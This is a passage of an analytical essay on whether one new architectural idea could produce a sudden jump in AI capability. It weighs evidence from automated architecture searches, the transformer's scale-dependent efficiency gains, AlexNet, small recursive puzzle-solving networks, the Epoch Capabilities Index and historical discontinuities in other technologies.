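Autoresearch, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, comes closest to pure local search. Its roughly 630 lines of code train a small language model, and an AI agent can edit them. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and repeats this all night. The agent can edit the training procedure as well as the architecture, so this kind of search includes some of the areas where Byrnes thinks the missing idea may lie.

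VibeCodeHQ, a blog, reports that the agent found about 20 improvements in roughly 48 hours, that their benefits added up, and that all of them also worked in a model twice as deep. *AutoResearch* (2026), a personal web page, reports 700 changes and an 11 percent efficiency gain over two days. These figures are second-hand, and one chip can fit only 576 five-minute runs into 48 hours, so the agent must have used parallel runs or not given every change a full run if it made 700 changes. If the figures are roughly right and belong to the same experiment, the agent kept about 3 percent of its changes, and each kept change improved efficiency by about half a percent on average.

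Pepe and colleagues used autoresearch as a benchmark too. Within the fixed training time, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 reached an error of 0.968 bits per byte of text, lower than the best published result.

### Do stronger agents take larger steps?

The measured gains from all these searches are incremental. One of ASI-ARCH's experiments shows that a fairly large gain over a baseline can still be a small advance if the baseline was weak. Xu and colleagues had the system turn what it had learned from DeltaNet into general rules and apply them to three other designs with 340 million weights. GLA, the weakest of the three, gained 2.05 points, but this only brought it to 47.60 percent, slightly below where Mamba2 and HGRN2 had started. Those two gained 0.35 and 0.14 points.

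Stronger language models seem to need fewer attempts to find similar gains. ASI-ARCH's original search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and trained 1,773 designs. The GPT-6 Astra team trained 63 and had a similar gain on common-sense tests, despite starting from a more advanced baseline. In a later comparison, ASI-ARCH with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered the loss by 6.4 percent in 120 attempts. The lowest loss among the original 105 designs was 5.9 percent below DeltaNet's. These comparisons are rough because the baselines, training and selection all differed, but they are more consistent with agents choosing better small steps than with agents taking larger ones.

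Search results also depend on how a system uses its language model. When ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve each made 120 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ASI-ARCH's best loss was 6.4 percent below DeltaNet's, while OpenEvolve's was 0.9 percent below. If two searches use different language models, a difference in their results could therefore come from the surrounding software. To isolate the effect of a stronger language model, researchers would have to run the same system several times with each model, using the same baseline and budget, and record the size of each improvement as well as the final score.

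A sufficiently strong agent might be able to take a larger step. If an improvement needs four parts that are useless separately, a search that edits blindly might need a trillion attempts. An agent that understood why the parts belong together could write all four at once, as a human theorist could. This would weaken Shah's argument even for a fragile design, because the agent would not need similar designs that also work well to guide it. CFDN is not an example, because different agents contributed its parts one after another and relied on experiments to choose among them.

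The budgets were also far smaller than in Ofer's scenario. ASI-ARCH used about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $20,000 at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour. That is one fifty-thousandth of a billion dollars.

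## How past architectures arrived

AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017), both designed by hand, are the architectures most often cited as breakthroughs in modern AI, so their record is the natural place to look for evidence of whether one architectural idea can suddenly produce a system far better than everything before it.

### The transformer's first results

In 2017 the best translation programs either read a sentence one word at a time with a recurrent network or combined nearby words with a convolutional one. The top ones also used attention, which lets a network draw on any word in the sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and the convolutions and relied on attention alone.

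Most of the parts already existed. The overall plan, in which one half of the network reads the sentence and the other half writes the translation, was standard. So were the connections that skip a layer and the step that keeps numbers within a normal range. A few earlier networks had even used attention without recurrence. The formula for attention was an old one with a single change:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

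The product $QK^T$ compares each word's query with every word's key. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, which are used to average the values $V$. The new part is the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. Each comparison adds up $d_k$ products, so without the division its typical size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d_k}$. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 entries, which makes this a factor of eight. They suspected that such large numbers push the softmax into a range where training hardly changes the model.

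Dropping recurrence also suited the hardware. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, while an attention layer connects all the words in a fixed number of steps, so a chip can work on the whole sentence at once.

The next table gives the results on two standard tests. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. An ensemble combines several trained networks.

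| System | English to German | Training operations | English to French | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 40.46 | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 40.56 | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.29 | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
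| Small transformer | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

In German, the large transformer beat the best earlier single system by 2.4 points. That lead was about as large as the gap between the best of the four earlier single systems and the worst, ByteNet, which scored 23.75. In French, the large transformer beat the best ensemble by only half a point, and the small version did worse than every earlier system in the table. The savings in computation were more striking. The small transformer beat the best German ensemble with a twenty-third of the computation, and the large one beat the best French ensemble with about a fiftieth.

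The transformer was an unusually good result, but competing groups had already come close several times. The design was also robust. When Vaswani and colleagues replaced the fixed signals that mark each word's position with learned ones, the results were nearly identical.

### A lead that grew with computing power

The transformer proved more valuable than was clear from its first results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made it possible to train language models with less computation. By an earlier estimate, the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

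The team first took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern parts one at a time with older ones. For each version it measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes mattered little:

- A newer version of the simple function inside each layer saved a factor of 1.17.
- A newer way of marking word positions saved a factor of 1.44.
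- Placing the step that keeps numbers within range before each part of a layer instead of after it saved a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step saved a factor of 1.09.
- The modern rule for adjusting the weights saved a factor of 1.67.
- Different schedules for slowing down the learning made a difference of less than 5 percent.

The gains also did not multiply. Separate tests of four improvements implied a combined 3.55-fold saving in computation, but a transformer without all four needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine. Replacing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate how much a design depends on that part, and the same problem applies to the tests that removed parts from the LSTM.

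At this small size, all the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, saved a factor of only 7.9. Adding generous estimates for improvements that the team could not test still left the total below 100. To explain the missing factor of several hundred, the team trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million weights up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. It tuned the learning rate separately for each family and fitted the best results to the curve

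$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $C$ is the training computation, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the error falls as computation grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. A transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the difference came with the switch to the transformer.

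The transformer's gain is scale-dependent. It grows with the amount of computation because the curves have different slopes. Within the range the team measured, the saving rose from 7.9 times to 29 times. When the team extended the curves, the estimated saving was 77 times at 2017 budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain in how developers divide computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this in 2020, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should use more text than that rule recommended. At 2023 compute budgets, the better rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements reduced it by a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally,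 the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72 percent of this progress.

These large figures are extrapolations. The 2023 budget was more than ten thousand times the computation of the largest experiments, and the result depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. Changing that difference by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measured results at $10^{16}$ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might have helped the LSTM, since researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. The transformer remains the largest source of progress in all of these variants, but its exact share is uncertain.

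Their results also show that a single discovery can produce a smooth trend in measured efficiency. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods, efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all if the baseline is an ordinary transformer. Steady growth in measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence that progress consists of many small ideas.

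### What a small test can miss

Suppose that an old and a new design have the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer, and that the new one is barely better in a small test. The reducible part of the error is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{old design: } & 3.00\,C^{-0.067}\\ \text{new design: } & 2.96\,C^{-0.093}\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ is now the computation as a multiple of the small test.

| Computation | Error of old design | Error of new design | Saving from the new design |
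|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.39 | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 4.2 times |
| 1,000 | 1.89 | 1.56 | 8.0 times |

In the small test, the new design is 1.3 percent better, a difference that could easily be noise. At a thousand times the computation, the new design needs only an eighth as much computation as the old one to match its performance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even reduce performance at small scales but improve it at large ones.

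The record of architecture searches is weak evidence against a sudden arrival, because those searches ran on small networks. ASI-ARCH, for example, trained most of its designs with 20 million weights. Such searches found modest gains, but some of the designs they tried or rejected might have produced larger gains in a frontier model.

The usual reply is that developers scale up in stages. If a laboratory increased its computation tenfold at a time, the saving in the example would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 and then to 4.2 before reaching 8. The laboratory would know by the second stage that it had found something good, and other laboratories could find out the same way. Shah makes a similar point about the $10 million search that a laboratory would try first.

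The reply works best when the new design starts only slightly behind. With the same exponents, a design that is 2 percent worse in the small test takes the lead once computation roughly doubles, so almost any second test would reveal it. A design that is 10 percent worse needs about 40 times the computation to catch up, and one that is 20 percent worse needs about 1,100 times. A laboratory that drops the losers at each stage, as ASI-ARCH did, would never test those designs at a large enough size. Staged scaling therefore gives good warning of a design that survives the first stage, but it can leave an initially poor one undiscovered for years.

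If the fitted curves are extended downwards, they cross at around $10^{13}$ operations, which one graphics chip can perform in about a second. Even the smallest serious comparison would therefore have favoured the transformer, though nobody could have predicted its later value from that comparison alone. So far, the transformer is an example of a design whose advantage was hard to estimate in advance, not of one that looked bad until someone scaled it up.

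### The size of the jump in years

The same curves give a rough idea of how many years the transformer moved the field ahead. An LSTM would have needed roughly 300 times the computation of the large translation model to match the error a transformer reaches with that computation. This is more than the 77-fold difference when a transformer matches an LSTM, because the LSTM improves more slowly as computation grows. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, the computation behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the LSTM would have caught up in about four years.

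That is well short of ten years, the minimum for what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. The true figure was probably even smaller, because researchers would have made further progress on the competitors of 2017, which included convolutional networks and improved recurrent ones.

The jump would have been larger if the discovery had come later. At the 2023 budget, the LSTM would have needed about six years to catch up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues more generally that a method worth a factor of three today might be worth a factor of 100 if it were discovered after computing power had grown further. This supports Byrnes and Alexander's shared premise that a new idea could produce gains quickly if the chips already exist.

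According to the same essay, such delays should not last long, because larger budgets make a scale-dependent gain easier to notice. If the transformer had been missed until 2026, a badly built one might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and no researcher could overlook either gain. But somebody would first have to build one and give it a large enough budget. The argument is convincing for ideas that many people are likely to try, but less so for one as obscure as Byrnes expects the core of intelligence to be.

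### Do rival designs end up in the same place?

If most architectures performed equally well with equal computation, a sudden leap from a new one would be unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, that found nearly the same scaling exponent for different architectures. But a 2021 study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

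Their own comparison of older and newer transformers is the best recent evidence of convergence. Over a millionfold increase in computation, the difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would multiply the newer design's advantage by less than two, whereas the difference between the LSTM and the transformer would multiply the transformer's advantage by nearly 50. This fits the finding by Narang and colleagues, and by Zhao and colleagues in 2026, that most changes to the transformer make little difference.

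Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception within the transformer family. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, and each word passes through only a few of them, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold saving, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought cites two studies that found the gain grows with scale. One estimated a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the gain, but both suggest that designs with the same basic plan can diverge in efficiency.

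Variants of one design thus usually seem to converge, while different kinds of design do so less reliably. The evidence about different kinds of design comes almost entirely from one comparison, in which the architecture that performed worse dated from 1997.

### AlexNet and the supply of computing power

AlexNet was a convolutional network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet photo-recognition contest led many researchers to take up deep learning. AI Impacts compared its error rate with the results of the two previous years and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AlexNet as only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

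The trend covers only two years of contest results and shows fast progress, so it is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened. A win can be several years early and still change the direction of a field.

Shah attributed the change in 2012 to computing power, and the architecture fits his reading. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, and AlexNet was a larger one that its makers trained on graphics chips. Its particular design was not special either, since researchers later found many better ways to do the same thing. According to a 2020 analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. But even if computing power was the main cause, AlexNet shows that an idea can exist for decades and then succeed quickly once someone gives it enough hardware.

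### A tiny network that solved puzzles

In 2025 a new architecture attracted attention as a possible leap. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a network with 27 million weights, tiny by the standards of language models, that learned from only about 1,000 examples. It solved Sudoku puzzles, large mazes and some puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The design imitates the brain by having a slow part guide a fast one. The paper describes it as a step toward a framework for universal computation.

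The hierarchy mattered less than its makers had thought. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses traced the gains largely to recurrence, in which the network works on the same puzzle repeatedly, rather than to the division into slow and fast parts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published one such analysis, *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*.

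Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then built a simpler version without the hierarchy, the Tiny Recursive Model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first answer and a set of working notes in the form of numbers.
2. It revises the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the current notes.
3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
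4. It repeats the whole process up to 16 times, which gives it a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

This network has 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as the original. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a large general-purpose model, scored 53 and 3 percent on the same two tests in May 2025. The two models may not have been tested on exactly the same puzzles, and according to the paper, results below 5 percent on the harder test are mostly noise.

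Getting close to o3 on one test with a network this small is a remarkable gain in efficiency. It was not a jump in what the best systems could do, because o3 already did better on the first test and could do many other things, while the tiny networks only solved puzzles. The simplification is also evidence that the design was not fragile, since removing its supposedly special feature and three quarters of the weights left a network that did at least as well.

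*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes the general rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores, from near zero to near the human level, to test-time compute, the computation a system spends on a problem after training. The tiny networks are part of this trend, since their largest gains come from spending longer on each problem. Another entry, CompressARC, solved between 20 and 34 percent of the puzzles with just 76,000 weights. Several quite different designs therefore benefited from the same idea at about the same time.

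### The record across all models

Scores on individual tests can jump while general ability rises smoothly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. In each of the three, two straight lines fit the data best, which suggests that the pace changed once rather than increasing steadily.

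Epoch AI connects the faster rise with training methods, not architecture. It notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories and with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The timing is not exact, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated acceleration. But since then the index has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

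The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, without changing the architecture. Comparing R1 with V3 is therefore close to a controlled experiment. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The new training method raised the score by 6.6 points, which fits Byrnes's view that a decisive idea could concern learning as easily as architecture.

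The largest single step since GPT-4 in the index's list of record-holders also came from a reasoning model. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, which was less than three months old. At the old rate of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months, so it came about seven months early. Three months later o1 added another 6 points, and together the two releases put the record about 13 months ahead of where the old rate would have put it. The step was clearly visible, but tiny compared with the jumps that AI Impacts looks for.

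No laboratory has kept a long lead recently. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-4 was an outlier, leading the index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and each new leader typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Even the methods behind reasoning models, a real advance, reached competitors within months.

Almost all leading models in the period this record covers were descendants of the transformer. The record shows that developers can adopt a major new idea about training within one family of designs without a jump equal to many years of progress. It can't show whether a new family would arrive as smoothly.

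### Large jumps in other technologies

AI has had few changes of architecture, so other technologies can help estimate how often big jumps happen. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more.

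Many of these jumps appeared in ragged data where it was hard to say what the trend was. The group counted only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
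- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missiles
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat this share as an upper limit for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends, the image contest and the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had a jump of even ten years.

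These counts are hard to turn into a probability for AI, because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 would be about 0.2 percent. But 1.4 percent of all new data points were such jumps, and the Epoch index had 13 new record-holders in those months, which would make the chance about 17 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 100 because records are broken far more often in AI than they were for pyramids or bridges.

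Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a high bar in a fast-moving field. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the Epoch index would be 140 points, nearly four times the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A jump of two or three years could be extremely disruptive but would not appear in AI Impacts' statistics, so the absence of ten-year jumps in AI is less reassuring than it sounds.

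Grace found that jumps were much more frequent in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures close to the product's overall purpose. The 16 single-feature trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than other explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same destruction. If AI follows this pattern, a new architecture would be more likely to jump on one test, as the tiny puzzle-solvers did, than in general usefulness.

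Some jumps came from new basic science. Nuclear weapons drew on a source of energy nobody had used before, and the theory of the time seemed to rule out ceramic superconductors. These two cases are the closest parallels to the discovery Byrnes expects. Nuclear weapons received enormous funding soon after people understood that they were possible.

Other jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919 because no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine already flew at 30 miles per hour, and with enough range it would have put the record only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. By the time planes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, which put the record centuries ahead of that trend.

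Grace observes that people could have predicted the jump in missile speed by watching rockets instead of the aeroplanes that held the record. For AI, this would mean measuring how quickly a new design improves with computing power while it is still behind the leading designs. The method works only for designs that somebody is already scaling up, so it would give no warning of an idea that first appears in a single large run.

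Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply changed their rate of growth at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Superconductors show the pattern clearly, as the record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The transformer may fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its first result was only two BLEU points better, but its steeper curve kept widening the gap for years afterward.
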